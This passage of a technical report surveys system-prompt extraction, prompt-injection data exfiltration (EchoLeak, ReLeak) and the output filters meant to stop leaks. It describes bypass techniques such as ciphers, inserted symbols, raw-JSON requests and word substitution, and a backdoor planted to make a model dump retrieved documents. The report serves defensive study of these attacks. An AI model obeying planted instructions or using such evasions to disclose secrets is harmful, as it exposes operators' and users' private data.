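Inversion can recover only the parts of a prompt that affect the model's answers. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov give the example of a prompt that makes an assistant act as a historian until the user enters a keyword, and then as a technologist. Without the keyword, the inverter would recover only the historian's instructions. It may also fail to reproduce the prompt's worked examples exactly. A password that the assistant never uses when describing itself would probably be even harder to recover.

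More recent methods need fewer answers. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) trains an inverter to predict each token from those that follow it, so that it can work out a prompt from a single answer. The paper tests this on small models, including one with 0.6 billion parameters. The inverter looks for any prompt that would produce a similar answer, which may be enough to copy a product but does not establish what the original prompt was. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no existing method reliably recovers the exact input from output text or logits alone.

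### Long prompts and agents

Commercial system prompts can run to thousands of tokens, with tool definitions and detailed rules, and an agent may show its user only a final action. Li, Lin and colleagues tested extraction under these conditions in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (November 2026). They tested a chatbot running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with 150 different prompts, ranging from personas of about 100 tokens to real commercial prompts of more than 4,000. They also tested six agents that operate phones, web browsers or PCs through the screen. For these, they put their requests on web pages as visible text, and the agents leaked their prompts by typing a response.

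The study used two main measures of how faithful an extraction was. Sentence similarity compares the overall meaning of the original and recovered prompts. Structural keyword matching measures what share of the original's key terms, such as tool names and behavioural rules, appear in the recovered version. The researchers added keyword matching because word-overlap scores can be misleading. In their example, a sentence telling an agent to refuse to open a calendar scored 59 on BLEU against an original telling it to open the calendar, while a faithful rewording scored 2.5. Keyword matching doesn't fully solve this, because a reversed instruction can contain all the right keywords.

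The researchers' own attack, ExtraHerO, recovers a prompt section by section and uses each answer to choose the next request. The table compares it with a direct request and with output2prompt. Some of the chatbot's 150 prompts included defensive text, so its scores don't show how a completely undefended system would perform.

| Method | Chatbot: similarity | Chatbot: keywords | Six agents: similarity | Six agents: keywords |
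|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 49.8% | 16.5% | 52.6% to 62.9% | 0% |
| output2prompt | 41.0% | 0.3% | 51.7% to 69.7% | 0% to 3.9% |
| ExtraHerO | 75.1% | 30.9% | 78.0% to 86.8% | 4.0% to 76.9% |

The keyword scores are more informative than the similarity scores. A direct request recovered none of the agents' keywords but still scored over 50% for similarity, so a similarity of 80% greatly overstates how close the extracted text is to the original. ExtraHerO recovered most of the keywords from only one agent, MobileAgent. Its results also varied between sets of trials. In a separate chatbot test, it recovered 49.9% of the keywords from undefended prompts and 14.6% when the prompt prohibited disclosure.

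The very low scores for output2prompt suggest that inversion from ordinary answers works much better on short descriptions of an assistant's role than on long prompts full of tools and rules.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a recovered prompt helps with a later attack. Prompt injection against the chatbot succeeded in 13% of trials without a recovered prompt and in 77% with one from ExtraHerO. Part of this increase is probably because the researchers also worded the injected request differently. Even the output2prompt reconstructions, which contained almost none of the keywords, raised the success rate to 41%.

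### EchoLeak and its successors

Instructions planted in a document can extract much more than the system prompt. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails, chats and files. An attacker could exploit EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, by sending an email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the flaw exposed any data in Copilot's context, and the attack didn't depend on any specific action by the victim.

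Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, describes EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. The attacker plants instructions that make the model find private data and put it in a web address pointing to the attacker's server. A request to that address delivers the data. The attack works only on a system that has access to private data, reads text from outsiders and can send information out.

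Researchers at the security company Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May. The flaw had a critical severity score of 9.3. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything. The American cybersecurity agency CISA also listed no exploitation in its assessment, which is included in the public vulnerability record at GCVE (2025), but it made that assessment three days after the flaw became public.

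EchoLeak remains the better-documented case, but AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes three similar flaws that an attacker could also exploit just by sending an email. The hidden instructions took effect when a legitimate request from the user led Copilot to retrieve the message. The data then left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. The code could send data out even though the environment it ran in was documented as blocking outbound traffic. Checking the wording of Copilot's replies would therefore not have covered all three routes. Microsoft fixed the flaws between September 17 and November 15, and the researchers knew of no real attacks.

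## Filters that compare an answer with the secret

An operator who can't stop a model from copying its context can still check the model's output before anyone receives it. The check runs in ordinary software outside the model, so an attacker who gets the model to disclose a secret must also get it past the check.

### The filter as a function

A filter takes a draft answer y and some protected material p, which may be a text, a list of values or a set of patterns. A test s compares the two and produces a score. The operator chooses a threshold τ, and the filter F releases the draft only if the score stays below it:

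F(y) = y if s(y, p) < τ

F(y) = r otherwise

The substitute r may be an empty message, a fixed refusal or the draft with some words masked. The choice matters because an attacker can learn something from a refusal.

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* recommends running the same filter on an agent's replies, memory entries, logs and messages to other agents. Tool arguments need it too, because the leaks that Dong and colleagues measured occurred there.

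### Exact matches and shared runs of words

The simplest test searches the draft for the secret itself. The operator has to supply the exact values in advance, and the search takes negligible time. It works best for long random strings, because a forty-character access token won't appear in a harmless answer by chance. Short values are more likely to block harmless answers. If a door code is 2024, the filter blocks every answer that mentions that year.

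For secrets written in prose, an n-gram filter looks for shared runs of n consecutive words. Suppose a shop's customer-service assistant has this rule in its system prompt: "Refunds above 200 euros need approval from Dana Ruiz." The shop doesn't want customers to know the limit or the name. The sentence has nine words, so it contains 9 − 5 + 1 = 5 runs of five words, or 5-grams:

- refunds above 200 euros need
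- above 200 euros need approval
- 200 euros need approval from
- euros need approval from Dana
- need approval from Dana Ruiz

A filter that blocks any answer containing at least one of these runs, ignoring capitals, would treat four possible answers as follows.

| Draft answer | Shared 5-grams | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, refunds above 200 euros need approval from Dana Ruiz." | 5 | Blocked, correctly |
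| "Refunds above 200 euros require approval from Dana Ruiz." | 0 | Released, although it leaks the rule |
| "Dana Ruiz has to sign off any refund of more than 200 euros." | 0 | Released, although it leaks the rule |
| "Card payments above 200 euros need approval from your bank." | 2 | Blocked, although it is harmless |

The second answer changes only one word. It passes because "need" is the fifth of nine words and therefore belongs to all five runs.

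A smaller n catches more rewording but also blocks more harmless answers. With n = 2, the filter would stop the third answer because it contains "Dana Ruiz". It would also stop "Dana Ruiz will call you on Monday" and any answer that quotes a price of 200 euros. The filter also blocks more harmless answers when the protected text is longer. A system prompt of 4,000 words contains nearly 4,000 5-grams, and some of them may be everyday phrases such as "if you have any questions".

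An n-gram filter takes little more compute than an exact search, but it needs the whole protected text. For a system prompt, the operator can easily supply this text because they wrote it. For retrieved documents, the software has to update the protected text with every search, and a good answer may share wording with those documents.

### Patterns and names

Pattern filters search an answer for a kind of information, so they don't need a copy of the secret. A regular expression, which describes a pattern of characters, can find anything in the format of an email address or a payment card number. Names have no fixed format, so filters find them with a named-entity recogniser, a model that labels the people, places, organisations and amounts in a text. Regular expressions take almost no compute to run, and recognisers are usually much smaller than the assistant's own model.

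AWS offers ready-made categories for personal data and credentials, and lets customers train recognisers for their own types. It recommends masking most kinds of sensitive data, so that the rest of the answer stays useful. For passwords and private keys, it recommends blocking the whole answer. A larger model can also do the masking. Anthropic's *Библиотека промптов*, the Russian edition of its prompt library, includes an example prompt for having Claude replace personal details with "XXX", even when someone has disguised them with spaces between the characters.

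However, the type of a detail doesn't determine whether it is confidential. A customer who asks which phone number the shop has on file may get an answer with their own number masked. Masking Dana Ruiz's name still leaves the refund limit in the answer. AWS warns that overly broad masking can degrade answers so much that users work around the filter.

### Comparing meaning

An embedding filter compares the embeddings of the draft and the protected text, which are numerical representations of their meaning, and blocks the draft if their cosine similarity is too high. It needs the protected text or its embedding, and one run of a small model per answer. It could recognise "Dana Ruiz has to sign off any refund of more than 200 euros" as close to the original rule. But a one-sentence leak in a long answer may barely affect the embedding of the whole answer, so the filter has to compare shorter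 passages separately.

The threshold is also hard to set. Das and colleagues counted a prompt extraction as successful when its similarity to the original reached 0.9. A filter with that threshold could miss looser paraphrases. A much lower threshold could block harmless answers, since even poor guesses at a prompt scored fairly high in the inversion experiments. A sentence that denies the refund rule may score nearly as high as one that states it, because both concern the same subject.

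A judge is a second language model that reads the draft and decides whether it leaks. It can use more information, because the operator can tell it what is confidential, who will receive the answer and what that person already knows. With those instructions, it could block both rewordings of the refund rule and release the answer about card payments. It requires at least one more model run per answer, and if the protected text is 4,000 tokens long, the judge has to process those tokens each time.

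A judge can also make mistakes that a string search can't. It may give different verdicts on the same draft, and the draft may contain text that an attacker has worded to influence the verdict. According to the review *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), guard models are less effective against attackers who adapt, for example by spreading their instructions over several turns. A judge may also refuse to give a verdict. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* describes this problem for a model that screens users' messages, and tells developers to treat a refusal as a verdict of "harmful".

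In a game called Gandalf, persistent players found a combination of defences much harder to beat than each one separately. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) analysed 279,675 prompts from players trying to extract a password from one of three OpenAI models. One level checked the request and the response for certain strings, which players could get past by asking for the password in reverse. Another level used a judge that read both the request and the response. The last level combined both checks with a detailed secrecy instruction. The players who tried it had all beaten each defence separately, but only between 2.9% and 6.4% of them beat the combination, depending on the assistant's task.

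Pfister and colleagues resubmitted the last prompt of each session to all three defences to compare them on the same attacks. Only 14.5% of the attacks failed against all three, which suggests that the defences block different attacks.

### Answers that appear as the model writes them

Most chat products stream their answers, displaying each word soon after the model produces it. The filter can't take back a word the user has already read, so it has to hold some text back.

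A 5-gram filter needs to hold back only four words. When the fifth word of a protected run arrives, the user hasn't seen the first four, so the software can stop the answer before any of the run is shown. A filter for payment cards has to hold back the digits of a possible card number until it can determine whether the number is complete.

A judge that reads the whole answer removes the benefit of streaming. If a model writes 80 tokens per second, a 400-token answer takes five seconds, and the user sees nothing for those five seconds plus the time the judge takes to run. The operator can have the judge check one paragraph at a time instead, but this takes more runs and risks releasing the first half of a leak that only becomes recognisable in the second.

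### What string filters stopped in tests

Zhang and colleagues added a 5-gram filter to their prompt extraction experiments. The service returned an empty string if an answer shared any five consecutive words with the hidden prompt. The attack's success rate fell to 0% for Vicuna-13B (an open model), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is expected, because the attack relied on the model repeating the prompt, and a nearly complete copy will almost always trigger the filter.

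The researchers then asked for the prompt with a symbol between the words or in a simple cipher, and reversed the change afterwards. They tested this on three other models. The table gives the average share of prompts extracted across three collections.

| Model | No filter | 5-gram filter, altered answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 67.9% | 0.1% |
| Vicuna-33B | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 95.2% | 72.3% |

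The filter worked best on Alpaca-7B because that model was too weak to follow the formatting instructions. None of the three models could use the cipher effectively, so most successful attacks relied on the added symbols. An operator could defeat that trick by removing symbols before the comparison. But Zhang and colleagues point out that there are a vast number of possible alterations, and that more capable models can carry out more of them. Their evidence for this trend comes from only three models from different families, but the explanation is plausible. GPT-4, for instance, can write base64, a standard way of encoding data as text.

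They also saw signs of the same weakness in a real product. Microsoft's Bing Chat didn't reveal its system prompt when they asked in English, but did when they asked for it in Japanese. They suspected that a filter was blocking exact copies of the English text.

Das and colleagues tested a similar filter on newer models. The filter blocked any answer that contained the whole system prompt or a chunk of it longer than a set threshold. The table gives each model's highest extraction rate across three styles of request and three collections of prompts.

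| Model | Highest rate without a filter | Highest rate with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 99.0% | 32.3% |
| Falcon-3 | 95.2% | 7.5% |
| Gemma-2 | 89.4% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4 | 99.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.0% | 2.0% |

In 40 of the 45 combinations of model, request and collection, the filter reduced the rate to below 5%. The five exceptions all came from one collection of very short prompts, perhaps because a short prompt contains few chunks long enough to exceed the threshold. All three styles of request asked for the exact text, so these results don't show how the filter would handle a request to translate or encipher it.

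### A model trained to leak

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, tested a filter on a model in which they had planted a backdoor. They altered 5% of the examples used to fine-tune Gemma-2B-IT, a small open model from Google, so that whenever a question contained a certain trigger word, the model would output the documents that a retrieval system had just supplied. One version of the backdoor made the model copy the documents, and another made it paraphrase them.

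One filter compared the named entities in an answer with those in the retrieved text, and blocked the answer if the overlap exceeded 95%. On a set of medical exam questions, verbatim extraction fell from 97.0% to 0.0%, but paraphrased extraction fell only from 65.4% to 43.0%.

Much of this result follows from the definitions. Peng and colleagues counted an answer as a verbatim copy if its entity overlap exceeded 95%, the same limit that the filter used, so the filter would block nearly every successful verbatim extraction. They counted a paraphrase as successful if its overlap exceeded 61%, so paraphrases between 61% and 95% passed the filter and still counted as leaks. The filter blocked about a third of the successful paraphrases because they kept so many of the original names and terms.

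The experiment is still useful because the model's training worked against the defence. Telling the model not to repeat anything from its context reduced verbatim extraction only to 94.6% and paraphrased extraction only to 63.2%. The filter did better because it didn't depend on the model following instructions.

### The case for filtering

A filter's independence from the model is the strongest argument for using one. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared nine configurations, including one with no defence. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tests of AI systems. The assistant they tested ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and had three credentials in its system prompt. An automated attacker sent it ten requests per round for up to 500 rounds, using the highest-scoring requests to write those for the next round.

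Every single defence except the output filter eventually leaked credentials. Screening the users' requests failed at round 39 and secrecy rules in the prompt at round 49. The most durable alternative, which placed security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt, failed at round 277. The output filter, which blocked any response containing substrings of the system prompt, had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks, either alone or in combination with the other defences. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000.)

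Deep and colleagues argue that no request can change how a substring search makes its decision. They add that an output filter only has to recognise a known set of secrets, whereas an input filter has to anticipate every possible way of asking. But an attacker can ask the model to write a secret in many different forms, and their experiment could not detect most of them. The scoring program also searched for exact strings, so it gave an encoded or reworded credential a score of zero. The automated attacker used the same scores to choose which requests to develop, so it was not rewarded for finding encodings. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a secret, encoding it in base64 or spelling it out would get past both the filter and the scoring.

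The other defences also worked better together than their individual failures suggest. When the researchers removed the output filter from the combined defence, 23 of 5,000 attacks produced a leak. The highest score was 0.10, below the 0.30 that a single credential would have scored, so no credential leaked verbatim.

In ordinary use, however, nobody asks the model to disguise the secret, so even a filter that misses every paraphrase can prevent many accidental leaks. For example, a string filter on the tool calls could have caught the exact copies that Dong and colleagues counted.

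Anthropic's *Reduce prompt leak* recommends searching Claude's answers for keywords and patterns that might indicate a leak, but warns that no method is foolproof. In an earlier version of this guidance, Anthropic told developers to "try monitoring techniques first, like output screening and post-processing", before trying to make the prompt itself resistant to leaks. Monitoring comes first because elaborate secrecy instructions complicate the model's task and can lower the quality of its work, whereas an output check leaves the prompt unchanged. Anthropic also suggested using a second model to find subtler leaks.

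The current guidance also contains an example that shows the limits of keyword filters. The secret is an invented company formula for EBITDA (a measure of profit) that leaves stock compensation out of the overheads. The user supplies revenue of $100 million, production costs of $40 million, overheads of $30 million and stock compensation of $5 million. The model's sample answer gives an EBITDA of $35 million without mentioning the formula, so a keyword filter would have nothing to match. But subtracting production costs and overheads from revenue gives $30 million, so a reader who sees $35 million can guess that the formula excludes the $5 million of stock compensation.

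### A leak that the system prompt did not prevent

A test of a real support assistant shows why the operator needs to choose carefully what to put in p. In *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026), a researcher at the security company Quarkslab describes attacking a customer's pre-production system. The assistant had instructions not to discuss itself, and its system prompt never leaked in more than two hundred attempts. The first 129 attempts all asked the assistant about itself in some way and produced nothing.

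The testers then stopped asking about the assistant and asked it to answer in raw JSON, a format programs use to exchange data. The assistant responded with its internal data, including tool calls and their arguments, retrieved documents and the output of its safety classifier. It also disclosed internal procedures written for support staff.

El Yadini argues that a guardrail in the system prompt checks the question and not the answer, so output filtering is the only reliable fix. The test demonstrates the first point. The mock system that Quarkslab built to reproduce the attack passed the model's output to the user unchanged, so even a simple check for the names of internal data fields could have stopped some of these answers. However, an n-gram filter that protected only the system prompt would have caught none of this material, because the system prompt was the only thing that did not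 leak. The operator would also have had to protect tool results, classifier outputs and internal documents, and decide which parts customers were allowed to see.

### How often filters block harmless answers

Zhang, Peng, Das, Deep and their colleagues all report how many attacks succeeded against their filters, but none of the four studies gives a false-positive rate, so their results don't show whether the filters are usable in practice. The omission matters most for Peng and colleagues' entity filter, because a medical assistant is supposed to mention the drugs and diseases in the documents it retrieves. If a retrieved passage names only one drug, a correct answer that names it could reach an overlap of 100%.

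Pfister and colleagues measured how defences affect harmless requests by sending 1,000 ordinary prompts through each one, along with 60 legitimate prompts they wrote to resemble attacks. For most defences, the share of requests that got through differed greatly between the two sets. They conclude that an operator should test with requests from its own users, since messages to an IT help desk, for example, may look more like attacks than general conversation does. They also warn that blocking an answer whenever any one of several checks flags it may make an assistant much less useful.

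Tests of input screening sometimes report more. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) measures how often its detector flags harmless questions and how much delay it adds in typical and slow cases. These measurements apply to questions, so they can't replace the missing figures on answers.

An operator can collect the missing figures by running a filter on past answers without blocking anything and having someone check the answers it flags. The sample needs to be large. If a filter flags none of 60 harmless answers, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the usual 95% confidence limit. If it flags none of 3,000, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean ten harmless answers blocked a day for a service that sends 10,000 a day.

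## Filtering and training against memorised and harmful text

Much of the large-scale evidence on output filtering comes from attempts to stop models reciting memorised training text or giving dangerous instructions. In both cases the unwanted text comes from the model's weights rather than the prompt, but the filters work in much the same way as those for prompt leaks. For harmful text, a company has run the filters on live traffic and paid people to attack them.

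### Blocking memorised text as the model writes

A developer could compare every finished answer with the training data and discard any that match. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that works token by token instead. Their method, MemFree decoding, repeats three steps:

1. The model proposes the next token.
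2. The software joins this token to the nine before it and looks up whether that run of ten occurs in the training data.
3. If it does, the software sets the token's probability to zero and picks another.

The lookup used a Bloom filter, a compact table that occasionally matches a run that isn't on the list but never misses one that is. The filter took 1.6 gigabytes to cover the repeated runs in the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. Including runs that occur only once would have taken 40.5 gigabytes.

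Leaving those out makes sense because models mostly memorise what they see often. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), two models were given the start of a training passage. They produced the next 50 tokens exactly in under 1% of attempts when the passage occurred once in the training data. When it occurred ten or more times, the rates were 45% and 48.5%, though only 26 passages occurred that often.

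MemFree guarantees that no listed run appears in an answer, but a near-copy can still get through. If it blocks "need" in the shop's refund rule, the model could write "require" instead and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. The same one-word change got past the 5-gram filter. With runs of ten tokens, changing every tenth token is enough to avoid a match, so the other 90% can be copied exactly.

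Ippolito and colleagues found that open models with up to 6 billion parameters still produced near-copies of their training text when MemFree filtered the output. MemFree made the output less similar to the training text, but the average BLEU score stayed at about 60 out of 100. The models produced misspellings, changed the spacing or punctuation, or wrote "&" for "and". This can happen without any plan to evade the filter, because when the filter removes the most likely token, the next most likely is often a near-equivalent, and the memorised text still largely determines what follows.

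GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a filter that blocked suggestions overlapping with public code by about 150 characters. The filter blocked a square-root function from the video game Quake, but not a version with French variable names. Copilot also produced near-copies from unaltered prompts. Exact matching therefore understates how much a model has memorised. In *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report significantly more extraction when they count near-copies.

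Newer filters look for shorter fragments. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) introduced BloomScrub, which finds every shared run of at least 25 characters and merges overlapping ones. It therefore also catches passages stitched together from short quotes. The system then rewrites the passage or withholds it.

*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) measured how often a blocklist interferes with ordinary text, which the studies of confidentiality filters did not. A list of 2.24 million 10-grams, drawn from 9,870 passages, blocked 0.14% of ordinary tokens, no more than a list half that size. How much this disrupts answers depends on what the filter does after a match. MemFree would only replace the blocked tokens, whereas a filter that withheld the whole answer would block 43% of 400-token answers if matches were independent. Matches probably cluster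 in stock phrases, which would lower that share.

Another method needs no list of forbidden text. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) runs a small model trained only on openly licensed text alongside the main one, and limits how far the answer's token probabilities can move from the small model's. This closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the two models. With a 70-billion-parameter main model, it used about 10% more computation.

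### Extracting whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, tested models on 200 books and found that the amount memorised varied widely between models and between books. In extreme cases, a model had memorised an entire book.

Commercial products add refusals and filters, but these don't reliably prevent extraction. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025. They supplied the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text directly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 continued it only after many altered versions of the request. Counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude, 76.8% from Gemini, 70.3% from Grok and 4.0% from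 GPT-4.1.

These figures come from the best runs, and the settings differed, so they can't be used to rank the models by risk. Most runs on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, but 4.0% of that book is still about 3,200 words.

Gemini's filter sometimes returned an empty response with a link to guidance on reciting copyrighted material, but the researchers found settings that made this less common. Keeping each response short also helped them avoid output filters, and a filter that checks each response separately can miss a copy spread over hundreds of responses. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the first chapter, though it sometimes accepted an identical request later.

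Fine-tuning can make a model reproduce memorised text that it did not reproduce before. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, first asked the standard version of GPT-4o to write out passages of 81 books from plot summaries. It never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. Models trained only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced passages by more than 30 other authors, some over 460 words long. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels had a similar effect on the one book tested, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories had very little effect. This suggests that fine-tuning restored access to text the models had already memorised.

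The highest figures, 85% to 90% of a book, need to be read with care because they count every run of at least five matching words across a hundred attempts per excerpt. When the models wrote from other authors' books, about three quarters of the matching words were in runs of five to nine, and only 5.6% were in runs of more than 50. For some books, though, the longer runs alone covered a large share of the text, such as 68.9% of *Coraline*.

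*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) cites earlier work that used fine-tuning to extract pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT.

Some of Gemini's scores were lower because its output filter still blocked text after the fine-tuning. This favours filters, because changing the model's weights had weakened the model's own safeguards but had not disabled the separate filter.

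### Training a model not to recite

Developers can also train a model to avoid copying. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) collected 16,000 passages that a model could continue almost word for word, and had another model paraphrase each one. They then trained the first model to prefer the paraphrase to the original.

In a variant for chat models, the system prompt contained a switch. Training favoured the paraphrase when the switch was set to "no" and the original when it was set to "yes". The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, and Tulu 3 8B, a chat model built from it.

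| Model | Web passages copied | Book passages copied | Overlap in creative writing | Wanted quotations recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4% | 15.6% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with ParaPO | 21.6% | 1.6% | 12.9% | 1.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 19.9% | 1.2% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B with ParaPO | 15.7% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B with the switch at "no" | 7.6% | 0.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
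| Tulu 3 8B with the switch at "yes" | 16.1% | 0.4% | 8.6% | 27.5% |

The last column shows whether the model can quote a public-domain poem or the opening of a book on request. Plain ParaPO nearly eliminated this ability in the base model. The switch preserved it, but setting it to "no" also made the model follow instructions less well. A system prompt telling the untrained Tulu model not to copy barely changed its creative writing (8.4%) but reduced wanted quotations to 17.3%.

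The quotations come back when the switch changes, so the text must still be in the weights. Chen and colleagues also tried unlearning, which trains a model to forget a chosen set of texts. It removed nearly all copying from the chosen books but hardly affected creative writing.

*ParaPO* covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model for memorised Python functions, including ones that the model rewrote differently but with the same behaviour. It found a similar trade-off, in that every training method that reduced memorisation also made the model somewhat less useful.

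### Classifiers trained on a written policy

A model can explain a dangerous process in many ways, so a filter for harmful text can't rely on a list of forbidden passages. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained filters using a written policy, which it calls a constitution. The policy lists forbidden categories, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining school chemistry.

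A language model generates questions and answers for each category. Software then translates and paraphrases them and adds known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic uses these examples, together with harmless conversations, to train one classifier for questions and another for answers. The answer classifier estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if that estimate gets too high. Users can therefore read the answer as it is generated, whereas an ordinary judge would need to hold back the whole answer.

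In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attacks on the first prototype, none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that obtained detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype was impractical because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An implementation error also let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, so the software around a filter needs testing too.

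A revised version, which combined a question classifier and an answer classifier, reduced the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations, a difference not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000, and used 23.7% more computing power. On a sample of earlier attacks against the prototype, 14% succeeded against the model alone, 2% with the question classifier added and 0.5% with both, so adding the answer classifier made a fairly small difference.

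In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the system, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people got past at least one question, spending about 3,700 hours between them. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included encoding the answer and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

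The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), was designed to address that weakness. It replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. If a user has established that "food flavourings" stands for certain chemicals, the answer may look harmless to a filter that reads only the answer.

Adding a lighter first check then reduced the compute needed, since this check sends only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. In the final version, the check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations. The probe adds almost no compute because the model has already produced those activations.

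| System | Filtering cost relative to the old design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifier with a cheaper first check | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

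A vulnerability counted as serious if one attack got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version in the third row, with substantial effort and automated tools.

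The new design clearly adds less computation than the old one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an increase of roughly 1% for one of its models. The improvement in security is less certain because the counts of serious vulnerabilities are so small. At the old design's rate, testers would find about 3.7 on average in 198,000 queries, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

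Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 study to 0.05%. The drop is about a third relative to the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the old design.

### Which results apply to secrets in the context

A harm classifier detects a category of content that is forbidden to almost everyone. Anthropic exempts some users after checking them manually, but the policy stays the same across conversations. The company can therefore train one classifier on a huge number of examples and have hundreds of people attack it.

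A confidentiality filter has to recognise a particular fact, which may be only hours old. Whether that fact may be disclosed depends on the reader, as with Marta's diagnosis. A judge can receive these details when it runs, but a 4.4% jailbreak rate for chemical weapons is very weak evidence of how well it would use them.

The low refusal rates don't carry over either. Very few people ask Claude about chemical weapons, so even a filter that often misjudged such questions could block very little of the overall traffic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. An HR assistant discusses health and working hours every day, so a larger share of its harmless answers will resemble a leak. The 0.14% figure from the copyright blocklist is also a poor guide for a retrieval system, because its answers are supposed to share wording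 with the documents.

The two kinds of filter also differ in how much information an attacker needs to get past them. Anthropic's tests counted a serious failure only when an attack produced detailed answers to most of the questions, whereas a single word can reveal a diagnosis and a "yes" can confirm a suspicion. Disguising the answer also hinders an attacker less when the secret is short. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, two attacks that used disguised answers reduced a model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. That loss of accuracy is a problem for someone who needs a correct chemical procedure, but spelling out a password in code requires much less reasoning.

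Some of these findings do apply to prompt content. Ippolito and colleagues' result depends only on how exact matching works, so an n-gram filter on a system prompt has the same weakness. A filter that reads the question with the answer should help at least as much with secrets in the context, because "yes" looks harmless unless the filter also sees that the question was whether Marta has epilepsy. An operator could also use a first check that needs little compute, followed by a judge that needs more. A probe would need new training and testing, though, because Anthropic's was trained to detect dangerous content, not confidential content.

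The training results are more useful as a caution than as a way to protect prompts. A model can copy a secret that appears only once in its prompt, so a low rate of reciting training text doesn't show that the secret is safe. ParaPO's effect on quotations also suggests that general training against copying would make an assistant worse at giving account numbers and dates to people who should have them.

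A harm filter can also refuse openly, because someone who asks how to make a nerve agent learns nothing about the chemistry from a refusal. When the information is private, however, the refusal itself can reveal it. If Marta's manager asks the HR assistant whether each member of the team has a health condition, and it answers "no" for everyone except Marta, whose answer the filter blocks, the manager can infer that Marta has a condition.

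## What to send in place of a blocked answer

The HR assistant answered "no" for everyone except Marta, whose answer the filter blocked, so the manager still learned about her condition. When a filter blocks an answer only if it matches the secret, the user can infer the match from the block. How much a user can learn this way depends on how many possibilities one question can test and on what the system sends in place of the blocked answer.

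### How much a block reveals

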